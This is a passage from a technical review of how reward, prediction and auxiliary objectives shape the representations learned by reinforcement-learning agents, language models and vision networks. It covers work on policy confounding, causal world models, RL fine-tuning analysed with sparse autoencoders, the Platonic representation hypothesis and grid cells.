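| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
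| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects raised accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points over the same architecture trained without hiding. The best number of objects to hide depended on the encoder, and with SAVi, hiding four gave lower accuracy than hiding none. The strongest competing method that used SAVi scored 56.1%. It separates each object's own motion from its interactions and also reconstructs images.

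Hiding objects also helped in a task where an agent pushes a block to a target position, raising the success rate from 76.0% to 88.7%. This was close to the 91.3% achieved by a model that used about a hundred times as many numbers as input.

The counterfactual score is indirect evidence about what the network represents, because a separate network learned to answer the questions from the first network's predicted trajectories. Hiding an object from a predictor is also different from removing it from the world. In the bird example, a network that had to fill in a hidden predator after a call would learn the same 0.8 in all three worlds.

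Nam and colleagues define an object's "influence neighbourhood" as the smallest set of other variables that predicts its hidden state as well as all the other variables do together. They prove that a network can't minimise the error on hidden objects if it ignores this set, but state that the set need not consist of true causes. A variable can predict an object's state without influencing it if both share an unseen cause, such as dusk. They did not test the method on data with a known causal graph.

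### Habits that look like causes

Reward can also favour a feature that merely accompanies success. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level because the designers had always put the coin there. In other cases, the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation, and researchers call this policy confounding.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step carries a small penalty. During training the agent starts near the key, so once it has learned the task, it almost always has the key when it reaches the door. Its network can therefore ignore the key and use position alone. If the agent later starts beside the door without the key, it goes straight to the door and earns no reward.

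Suau shows that the quantity used to train the policy affects whether this habit forms. A policy-gradient algorithm can weight each update by the action value Q or by the advantage, which subtracts the average value V that the agent expects given its representation. Suau proves that the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̄]

where φ(s) is the representation and P is how often this state and action occur among all those that share it. Q̄ is the average value of the others. The more common a combination is, the smaller the first factor becomes.

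The next table applies this to two agents beside the door whose representations contain only their own positions. One chooses the best action half of the time, and the other does so 90% of the time.

| | Best action 50% of the time | Best action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has the key | 0.832 | 0.999 |
| Go to the door with the key: Q | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the door with the key: advantage | 0.305 | 0.006 |
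| Go to the door without the key: Q | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the door without the key: advantage | −0.695 | −0.994 |

When updates are weighted by Q, every success strongly reinforces going to the door, while a failure changes nothing because its weight is zero. If the advantage is used instead, familiar successes soon have almost no effect, and a rare failure strongly discourages the action. This gives the network an incentive to distinguish having the key from not having it.

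Both methods give the same update when averaged over unlimited experience. They differ in practice because training uses small batches, which may contain no failures. Consistent with this, larger batches helped the agents trained on Q in two of three small gridworlds, but had little effect in the third.

In all three gridworlds, PPO agents trained on the advantage still performed well when a test forced them off their usual path, while those trained on Q did poorly. The benefit disappeared when Suau normalised the advantages, as most versions of PPO do. Normalisation rescales each batch to a standard spread, so the tiny values from familiar situations become large again. An advantage-based algorithm alone is therefore not enough to prevent such habits.

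Suau also compared the agents' action probabilities with and without the key. The key affected the choices of agents trained on the advantage more than those of the other agents, but this doesn't show whether the other agents' networks had discarded information about the key or just didn't use it. The gridworlds were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau says the advantage doesn't guarantee a causal representation.

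### What an agent must know to handle any change

The corridor agent failed after a single change to its starting position. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. This theorem concerns a single goal in many altered versions of a world, while the theorem by Richens and colleagues about general agents concerns many goals in one world.

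The causal model is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. A shift replaces a variable V with f(V), where the rule f doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, it could fix V at one value, add a constant to it or swap "call" and "silence". Shifts can also be combined so that each occurs with a certain probability. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because they can be defined without knowing the causal graph. The agent knows which shift has occurred, like a doctor who moves to a new ward and knows that all the patients there have received a particular drug.

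The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must forage or hide without seeing or hearing anything. Foraging earns 1 if there is no predator and −3 if there is one, while hiding earns 0. A researcher plays a call with probability q and otherwise removes any predator. If p is the chance of a predator after a played call, the average reward for foraging is

q(1 − 4p) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 4pq.

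The best agent forages if q is below 1/(4p) and hides if q is above it. The agent switches at q = 0.5 if predators cause calls (p = 0.5), and at about q = 0.31 if calls attract predators (p = 0.8). An observer who knows the rewards can therefore calculate p from the agent's choices. A similar test with enforced silence gives 0.5 again if predators cause calls, but 0.2 if calls attract predators, so the observer can infer from the difference between 0.8 and 0.2 that calls attract predators.

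The full proof starts with the direct causes of the reward and works back through their causes. It recovers the graph and probabilities for every variable that affects the reward, including ones the agent never observes, but not for other variables. The agent's choices in this example would not reveal whether predators cause calls, because that makes no difference to its reward.

If the agent is nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. The procedure may then miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies after such shifts.

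### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires the agent to decide well under every mixture of shifts to every relevant variable, far more than any ordinary test of robustness requires. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. The theorem also excludes tasks in which one decision is always best, such as hiding in a perfectly safe burrow. In rare, finely balanced worlds, a cause may change how much the reward varies but not its average. Such a cause never affects the best decision, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

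Their proof covers only decisions that don't change the parts of the environment that determine the reward. It therefore applies to image classification but not to most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including some that see only part of its state. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), assumes perfectly optimal agents and gives an example in which two agents share a reward. One agent's choices reveal that a variable only the other can see has no effect on that reward.

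Like the theorem about general agents, this one doesn't show that the agent uses the model encoded in its policy. It also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Suppose the foraging agent learned only from passive records of calls and predators, and a researcher then plays a call 40% of the time and removes any predator the other 60%. The agent should forage if predators cause calls and hide if calls attract predators. The records fit both explanations equally well, so without further assumptions the agent can't tell which is true.

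## What happens when prediction and reward train the same network?

In the jet engine simulator, reward taught an encoder about the fouling and prediction taught it about the wear. An operator would want an agent that tracks both, so the obvious remedy is to use both signals. When researchers add prediction to reward in this way, they call it an auxiliary objective. They can arrange the training in several ways:

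- In joint training, both signals adjust one encoder at the same time.
- In sequential training, prediction trains the encoder first and reward comes afterwards. The designer can freeze the encoder in between or let reward continue to change it.
- With separate modules, both signals are active throughout, but only prediction adjusts the encoder. Reward adjusts the policy that reads the encoder's output.

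Joint training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_reward + c × L_prediction

The weight c on the latent prediction error can determine what the encoder keeps. Suppose a fair coin flip decides at each step whether a predator is present, and the network has to predict a penalty of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The encoder can output either the penalty or a constant. If it outputs a constant, the network can predict the encoder's next output perfectly, but its best guess for the penalty is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If it outputs the penalty, the network can predict the penalty perfectly, but its best guess for the encoder's next output is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 multiplied by c. Encoding whether the predator is present therefore lowers the total loss only if c is below 1.

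An encoder that can shrink its output escapes this conflict, since outputs of 0 and 0.1 cut the prediction error to 0.0025.

### What an auxiliary task guarantees

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that combines latent prediction with a second output trained to match some function of the observation, such as the reward. The proof assumes that each observation and action lead to exactly one next observation, and that training brings both errors to zero. Under these assumptions, two observations can share a representation only if that function has the same value for both, now and after every possible sequence of actions.

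The proof starts with two observations that share a representation. The second output is the same for both and always correct, so the auxiliary function must have the same value for both. The predictor also gives them the same next representation after any given action. This prediction is correct too, so the observations that follow also share a representation, and the same argument applies to them. The resulting classes are those of bisimulation, with the auxiliary function in place of the reward.

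Yu and colleagues tested this on images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and one particular number earns a reward of 1. The reward has only two values, but the theorem requires nine classes, one for each number. If the rewarded number is four, the current reward separates four from the rest. The other numbers differ in how many actions it takes to reach four and in whether those actions add or remove objects. Three and five, for example, are both one action away, but reaching four means adding an object in one case and removing one in the other.

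The trained network formed nine clusters, and a separate decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions from them. Reward alone produced only a rough grouping into 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8, and with latent prediction alone, the representation collapsed. When the researchers replaced the reward with a random function that gave almost every image a different value, the decoder could recover the positions and some of the colours and shapes.

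The theorem's guarantee is one-way, since it doesn't require the network to merge equivalent observations. In the experiment, clusters sometimes spread out again during training, and the published plots show them at their most compact.

The theorem also implies that an encoder trained on two objectives need not preserve everything that each seems to require. In the sixteen-state world, an encoder trained on next-frame prediction and the food reward would have to represent the weather. If latent prediction replaced next-frame prediction, the encoder could ignore the weather, because latent prediction alone requires no distinctions between states and the weather never affects the food. Adding the reward does preserve features that affect the reward, as Pendharkar's reward labels did for the unpredictable bit.

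### Prediction first, then reward

In the jet engine simulator, *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* found that the two objectives worked better in sequence than jointly. Pretraining the encoder once with JEPA, freezing it, and then training a policy on top of it with PPO produced an agent that got as much reward as one trained from start to finish with PPO on the simulator's default reward. Its encoder also recovered the wear better, and could be reused for other tasks, each with its own policy.

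Freezing the encoder protects its representation of wear because reward training can no longer overwrite it. But reward training also can't restore information that prediction training dropped. If the pretrained encoder had lost all information about an unpredictable threat, no policy trained on its output could react to that threat.

The equal reward is therefore surprising, because the task requires the agent to react to fouling and the JEPA encoder was insensitive to it. The policy may have used a faint trace of the fouling, or it may have earned the same reward by using the wear. Removing each kind of information from the frozen representation would help distinguish these explanations.

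### Closer to ideal beliefs

When the modules are separate, the encoder can keep learning from the situations the policy encounters as it improves. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* to test whether prediction brings an agent's memory closer to the ideal belief state. Their agents learned by meta-reinforcement learning, in which the task's details change from one episode to the next and the agent has to work them out from experience. In one task, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines whose payout rates are new in each episode.

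All the agents had a recurrent network followed by a narrow layer. In the baseline agents, reward trained the whole network. In the others, the recurrent network and the narrow layer learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the policy learned from the reward itself.

To compare these memories, Kuo and colleagues fitted mappings in both directions, from the network's activity to the ideal belief and back. An ordinary probe tests only the first mapping, so it can't detect whether the network keeps distinctions that the belief doesn't need. For example, after one win and one loss on a machine, the ideal belief is the same whichever came first. A network that also stores the order would pass the probe, but the mapping back would be inaccurate because the network has several states for one belief. Kuo and colleagues also checked whether the agent would earn as much if it acted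 on the mapped states.

On the slot machines, both kinds of agent earned close to the maximum, but the narrow layer matched the ideal beliefs better in the agents trained to predict. The baseline's narrow layer was the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Training on reward taught the baseline to behave well but didn't give it an equally compact memory.

In harder tasks, prediction improved behaviour too. In the Tiger task, one door hides treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening for the tiger gives a reward of −1, and what the agent hears is sometimes wrong. If each sound is right 80% of the time, opening the door that seems safe after one sound gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After two sounds that agree, the probability that the door is safe rises to 94%, and the expected reward is about 3.5. The agent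 therefore needs a belief that reflects the strength of the evidence. In the most difficult version, where the tiger moves and the sounds are less reliable, only the agents trained to predict came close to the best possible return.

Another task has ten ordinary slot machines, one of which pays 5 while the others pay 1. An eleventh machine pays little, but its payout identifies the machine that pays 5. A payout of 0.3, for instance, means machine three. The baseline agents learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use its payout to choose among the others. The agents trained to predict learned the best strategy.

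Kuo and colleagues also trained the encoder with the reward gradient and the prediction loss together. This brought the representation slightly closer to the ideal beliefs in the task with two slot machines but moved it further away in the task with eleven, so they conclude that the extra gradient isn't necessary. However, their prediction loss already included the reward, so it directly pushed the encoder to keep whatever the reward depended on, unlike the loss used for the JEPA encoder in the engine simulator. The tasks also had to be small enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal beliefs.

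### What a blind robot hand knows about a ball

*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Miller, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) applied joint training to simulated robots without cameras. In two tasks, a robot hand could sense its own joints and had 17 sensors that registered only contact or no contact. In the Baoding task, the hand had to rotate two balls around each other in its palm.

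Agents trained with PPO alone averaged 5 rotations in ten seconds. Agents that also predicted their own future representations (latent prediction), using a larger store of past experience for the prediction loss, averaged 17. Miller and colleagues estimated that adding latent prediction nearly tripled the mutual information between the agents' representations and the balls' true positions and movements. Only the representation of the agent with latent prediction carried measurable information about individual position coordinates.

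In a task where the hand bounced a single ball, PPO alone gave the highest mutual information, even though agents that also used latent prediction bounced the ball more often (79 times in ten seconds, compared with 69 for PPO alone). Miller and colleagues attribute this to the PPO agent's repetitive movement. When hand and ball repeat the same cycle, the hand's position indicates the ball's position, so a representation of the hand also appears to track the ball. Testing all the encoders on the same recorded movements would remove this effect.

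In the Baoding task, agents that had to reconstruct only their contact readings did much better than agents that also had to reconstruct their joint readings. Adding targets to the auxiliary objective can therefore interfere with learning the useful ones.

### A comparison with the brain

Neuroscientists have linked the hippocampus to prediction and the striatum to learning from reward. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, built a network with a counterpart for each region. An encoder, which they compare to the visual cortex, feeds one module that predicts future representations and another that estimates action values. The losses from both modules train the encoder. The prediction loss includes a term that pushes the representations of randomly chosen observations apart, which keeps the encoder from giving every observation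 the same representation.

The researchers then looked for effects that other laboratories had found in animals:

| Finding in animals | Counterpart in the network | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal cells respond to particular places | Prediction module | Much rarer without the prediction loss |
| More of these cells respond to places near a reward | Prediction module | Attributed to value learning in the shared encoder |
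| Hippocampal activity near the end of a corridor depends on whether the animal is on a left-turn or right-turn trial | Prediction module | Required the prediction loss |
| Cells in a monkey's visual cortex change their preferences when unrelated images start to follow one another | Encoder | Required the prediction loss |
| Slightly more cells in a mouse's visual cortex come to prefer a rewarded pattern | Encoder | Attributed to the value loss |

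In a network trained with both losses, the loss on one module reproduced published effects in another. For example, the value loss changed the prediction module through their shared encoder. But the comparison is qualitative. The network matched the direction of the published effects but was not fitted to neural recordings, so a different combination of objectives might match them equally well.

The same experiments show when prediction helps an agent learn. In an 8×8 grid with a hidden reward, prediction helped most when the representation was small, and the benefit disappeared as the results of actions became more random. Agents that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster when the reward moved. But when the connections between squares changed, agents with the prediction loss did worse than agents trained only to keep observations apart. The encoders trained with the prediction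 loss had learned the old connections, and the researchers had frozen those encoders before the change.

### Language models learn from prediction, then reward

Language models are the largest case of sequential training. They first learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. Most of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning usually updates the encoder too, so it could change the concepts the model learned from prediction, add new ones, or only change how the model uses them.

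Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how reward can greatly improve a model's behaviour by making it use an existing skill more often. They trained transformers to determine whether a string of 50 bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. In one version, 25% of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the other 75% gave only the answer. The model learned from prediction to carry out the long method correctly, but to use it only 25% of the time. Otherwise it guessed, so its sampled answers were right in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of cases. When it always chose the most likely next token, it gave only the answer and did no better than chance.

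Now suppose training keeps only the correct answers. Long answers make up 0.25/0.625 = 40% of these. If the model learns to match that share, another round raises it to 57%, and a third to 73%. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a small number of reinforcement learning steps. Switching to reward too early in pretraining sometimes made the answers longer without making them correct, presumably because the model had not yet learned the method.

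In Allchin's even-or-odd task, by contrast, agents had to discover the running count from reward alone and often failed. A policy gradient can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces sometimes. Tsilivis and colleagues measured behaviour, so finding out what changes inside the network requires other studies.

### Evidence that reward reuses existing concepts

One approach is to count the weights that reinforcement learning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many weights stay the same even when all of them are trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, found that roughly 20% of weights change. These counts are only indirect evidence about representations, because changing a few weights in an early layer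 can alter the activity in every later one.

More direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers label each feature by the text that activates it. A related tool, the crosscoder, builds one dictionary for several models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used it to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict worked solutions written by a teacher model. They started from the same base model and used the same dataset for both. They scored each feature by

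share = size in tuned model / (size in base model + size in tuned model)

where "size" measures how much the feature contributes to the dictionary's reconstruction of that model's activity. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share of 1 means that only the tuned model uses it.

Most features had a share near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with shares above 0.8 and made others almost exclusive to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. Its most distinctive features kept changing during training, while those from supervised fine-tuning appeared early and mostly stayed.

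Supervised fine-tuning is itself a form of next-token prediction, so if anything, this result suggests that reward preserves concepts better than prediction does. The source of the text may explain the difference, since the supervised model had to imitate another model's solutions, while the reward-trained model learned from its own.

Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features (50 in one model and 16 in another) that were more active after reinforcement learning across five kinds of question. Switching these features off in the reward-trained models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the test questions. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of failures. But the test used only questions that the base model had answered wrongly and the reward-trained model correctly, so any edit could only lower the reward-trained model's score and raise the base model's. On questions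 with four options, an edit that just made the base model guess would correct about 25% of its failures, so the effect needs to be compared with that of equally large edits to random features.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed one dictionary of 12,288 features through 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve maths problems. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the output. Features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and new steps became stronger, while those for the people, objects and units in the problems became weaker.

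The reward required a correct answer inside a special marker. Du and colleagues separated these two requirements, then strengthened the growing features in the original model without any further training:

| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any format | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

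Most of the measured improvement came from marking the answer, and strengthening existing features reproduced it. The changes in correctness were within the margin of error. The researchers also examined 29 problems that a related model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterward. The original model solved 23.5% of them on average with a single random sample, and all 29 within 64 samples.

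In the third study, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to choose the best move in noughts and crosses. Without this training, the models chose it in at most 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format. After training, they chose it in 27% to 76%.

Nagar and Tan found that training neither added nor removed information about the concepts they tested, but changed which ones dominated the network's activity. They mapped the activity in a middle layer of the best model and measured how well each property of the board separated positions along the map's main axis. With training, the score for which player was to move fell from 5,285 to 316, while the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The score for the strategic situation, such as a threat that the player must block, rose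 only from 82 to 194. On boards that were rotations or reflections of one another, the model chose corresponding moves only a little over half the time.

These scores measure prominence, so a concept with a low score can still be present and useful. The strategic score more than doubled, and the model could have used strategic information in a direction that the map's main axis doesn't show. The study is stronger evidence that reward rearranges existing information than that the model learned no strategy.

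### Evidence for a deeper change

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) supports the opposing view. It treats a model's activity during a long answer as a series of switches between a small number of internal states. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, those tuned for reasoning had more clearly differentiated patterns of switching than their base models. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on difficult problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the model's internal dynamics globally. But the result can't be credited to reward alone, because "reasoning fine-tuning" can include supervised training on worked solutions, which introduced many new features in the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

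Some of the evidence from Du and colleagues also suggests that reinforcement learning changed more than formatting. When they continued it for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Removing a set of features involved in arithmetic from the reward-trained model lowered accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features made almost no difference. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added.

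The models differed partly in how long the arithmetic features stayed active. In the reward-trained model, they remained active as it wrote its answer, while in the original model they faded. Reward had therefore changed how the model sustained a computation, though the features already existed. Comparing feature dictionaries could easily miss this change, but tracking activity over time would detect it. This difference in method may explain why some studies find small, local changes and others find a global reorganisation.

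A feature that separates high-reward solutions from low-reward ones may not represent good reasoning, even if it seems to. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found such features in Llama-3.1-8B, but most of the separation came from whether the solution was complete. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier that used only the solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section had ended could distinguish the two groups moderately well.

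For small models and short periods of reward training, the evidence suggests that reward training reuses concepts the model already has. It is harder to establish whether reward can create an entirely new concept, because researchers would have to show that the concept was absent beforehand. A feature that was rare or weak in the original model can look new. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task with known features to test this, but they report no results from it.

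## How much do data and architecture matter beside the objective?

Most comparisons between objectives also change something else, such as the network or the images. In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) kept both as constant as they could. They used a virtual rodent that climbs out of a bowl, jumps over gaps, taps an orb twice with the right delay and searches a maze for orbs. The rodent's visual encoder learned from reward, along with the rest of the agent. The researchers then trained the same architecture in seven other ways, on images from the rodent's exploration. Four networks learned from labels to predict the reward, the task, the body's orientation or all three. Two learned to reconstruct the image, and one learned to judge whether two images were consecutive.

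The researchers showed every network the same 2,048 images and applied similarity analysis at four depths. Many pairs of networks had a similarity close to 1 in the first of these layers, but many were close to 0 in the last. The reward-trained network differed most from the others on average, particularly in the first three layers. Its closest matches included the networks trained to identify the task. The rodent receives no cue about which task it faces, so it must work this out from what it sees.

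Untrained networks were also fairly similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone accounts for some of the agreement. This similarity had faded by the last layer in many networks, though it faded less in those trained on reconstruction or orientation.

The networks also differed in how many dimensions their activity occupied. The table gives the average number of principal components needed to explain 85% of the variance in the last layer.

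| Training | Components |
|---|---|
| Predict the reward | 1.33 |
| Predict the orientation | 3.67 |
| Identify the task | 4.33 |
| Judge whether images are consecutive | 5.33 |
| All three labels | 7 |
| Reconstruct the image (two methods) | 8 and 10.67 |
| Reward | 22 |

A copy of the encoder trained to predict the rodent's next action from images did very poorly, and when it also received information about the body's posture and movement, it learned to ignore the images. This makes it less likely that the 22 components reflect the 38 numbers through which the rodent controls its body. Since the tasks can't be done well without vision, Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the rodent uses vision to identify goals and guide its behaviour over longer periods. The reward-trained network matched recordings from mouse visual cortex as well as the best of the other networks did.

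Only one reward-trained network, the rodent's, was available, compared with three for each other objective. Networks trained on the same one of those other objectives were usually very similar, but Allchin's reward-trained agents varied widely between runs, so a second rodent network could have differed from the first. The rodent's encoder also fed into a larger agent with a memory and a sense of its own body, which the other networks lacked. The result is good evidence that training method matters in later layers, but it doesn't isolate reward as the cause.

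### Why easy features win

A network's initial state can also influence which features it learns. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained vision networks on images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. A linear probe could decode all three features from untrained networks, colour most accurately and texture least. They then made two features predict the label equally well, as would happen if every triangle were red and every red object were a triangle. Training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as the probe's accuracy on untrained networks. Sometimes the neglected feature became harder to decode than it had been before training.

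An easy feature can even displace a more useful one. In a second experiment, small networks received 32 bits containing two clues to a label. A weighted sum of the bits could extract the easy clue, but the hard clue required XOR, which checks whether bits differ. The hard clue matched the label 90% of the time, yet the networks relied more on the easy clue even when it matched only 80% of the time.

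A likely reason is that knowing one of two random bits reveals nothing about whether they differ. Gradient descent therefore has little to strengthen until the network begins to combine the bits, while the easy clue improves predictions immediately. The feature learned faster also dominated in the red-square example. However, the XOR networks had only 256 training examples, and with more data they might have relied more on the harder clue.

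In the image experiments, the task affected similarity much more than the choice between two architectures did. Even so, networks trained on different tasks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. Similarity scores can also miss important differences. For example, a network trained to report both the easy and the hard clue scored as very similar to one trained on a perfectly reliable easy clue alone.

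Suppose two networks represent the same 40 independent binary features equally strongly, and one of them also represents whether a predator is present. Across random pairs of inputs, the squared distances in the two networks have a correlation of √(40/41), or about 0.99. By this measure the networks would seem almost identical, although an agent could use only one of them to detect the predator.

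### Do capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives, data and architectures are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It proposes three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding a good representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

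They also describe what the shared representation might be. Some contrastive networks learn to tell events that occur close together from events paired at random. In an idealised world, the best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where the left side measures the similarity of events a and b, and the probabilities describe how often they occur near each other. If umbrellas are four times as likely near rain as elsewhere on average, their similarity is log 4 ≈ 1.39 plus the constant. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from words would arrive at the same value. But the derivation requires pictures and words to carry all the information about the events, and it covers only this family of objectives. It doesn't apply to training on reward.

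Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. To measure this, the researchers gave the language model captions and the vision model the matching images, then calculated the share of each item's nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, that means 1.6 shared neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the remaining difference comes from information that the captions leave out.

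Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider networks produce higher scores by chance when there are few test items, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeated the whole analysis each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

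The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

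How similar two networks appear also depends on the test images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets to test whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The training objective strongly affected this consistency, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. Relative similarities were most consistent for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Agreement between networks on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence of a universal representation, especially for networks trained to classify images.

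Architecture seemed more important in a test on world models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained identical predictors on the outputs of different frozen image encoders. Predictors that used transformer encoders generally became more alike during training, but one that used ResNet, a convolutional encoder, remained different from them. All the predictors had the same objective, so the study didn't test whether the objective matters more than architecture. ResNet also gave the worst planning results in most environments, which might explain the difference, since weak models should differ under the hypothesis. But in one maze its success rate was 76%, above the 72% to 74% of three larger transformer encoders, and its predictor was still the least similar to the reference model.

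### Does convergence extend to reward-trained agents?

Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may rely on shortcuts. The virtual rodent learned only four tasks, and the DQN and PPO agents that represented the same maze differently learned only one, so neither result refutes the hypothesis. But the main evidence for convergence comes from vision and language models, which don't learn by acting in an environment.

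The closest test so far is *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examined models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It measured whether situations with similar representations also called for similar movements of the robot's arm. Across 12 models, this measure correlated with success on simulated tasks (0.72). In a separate comparison of eight vision-language models, it predicted success after robot training (0.68), while scores for answering questions about images did not (−0.15).

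More capable robot models therefore tend to organise what they see in a way that fits how the robot has to move. Xie and colleagues compared the models with recorded movements rather than with other networks, so this is a different claim from convergence between networks. They also didn't compare objectives. A direct test would involve training large agents on reward across many tasks and comparing them with predictive networks of similar ability. It would also need probes for particular features, because two networks can mostly agree on which inputs are similar and still represent a threat differently. Thomas adds that the evidence for convergence reflects the standard way of training on observations, and that training on interventions might give a different result.

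### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about navigation. Grid cells in the mammalian brain each fire when the animal is at any point on a hexagonal lattice of locations. They help with path integration, or tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Several research groups reported that artificial networks trained on path integration also developed grid cells, which suggested that the task explains the pattern.

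Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test whether learning to track position produces grid cells. Most networks tracked position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid cells, even though they concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before and counted any network with a single grid-like unit.

The result depended mainly on how the network was trained to output its position. Grid cells didn't appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of output units that each responded around one spot. They appeared when each output unit also had a ring of suppression around its spot, with particular widths and strengths. The width determined the grid's spacing. When the researchers varied the sizes and numbers of these spots, as in real place cells (brain cells that respond to particular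 locations), the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

The form of the target is arguably part of the objective, since it defines the error. But every version of the target required the network to track position, and most networks learned to do so. The navigation task therefore determined what they tracked, while the design of the output largely determined whether they represented it with grid cells.

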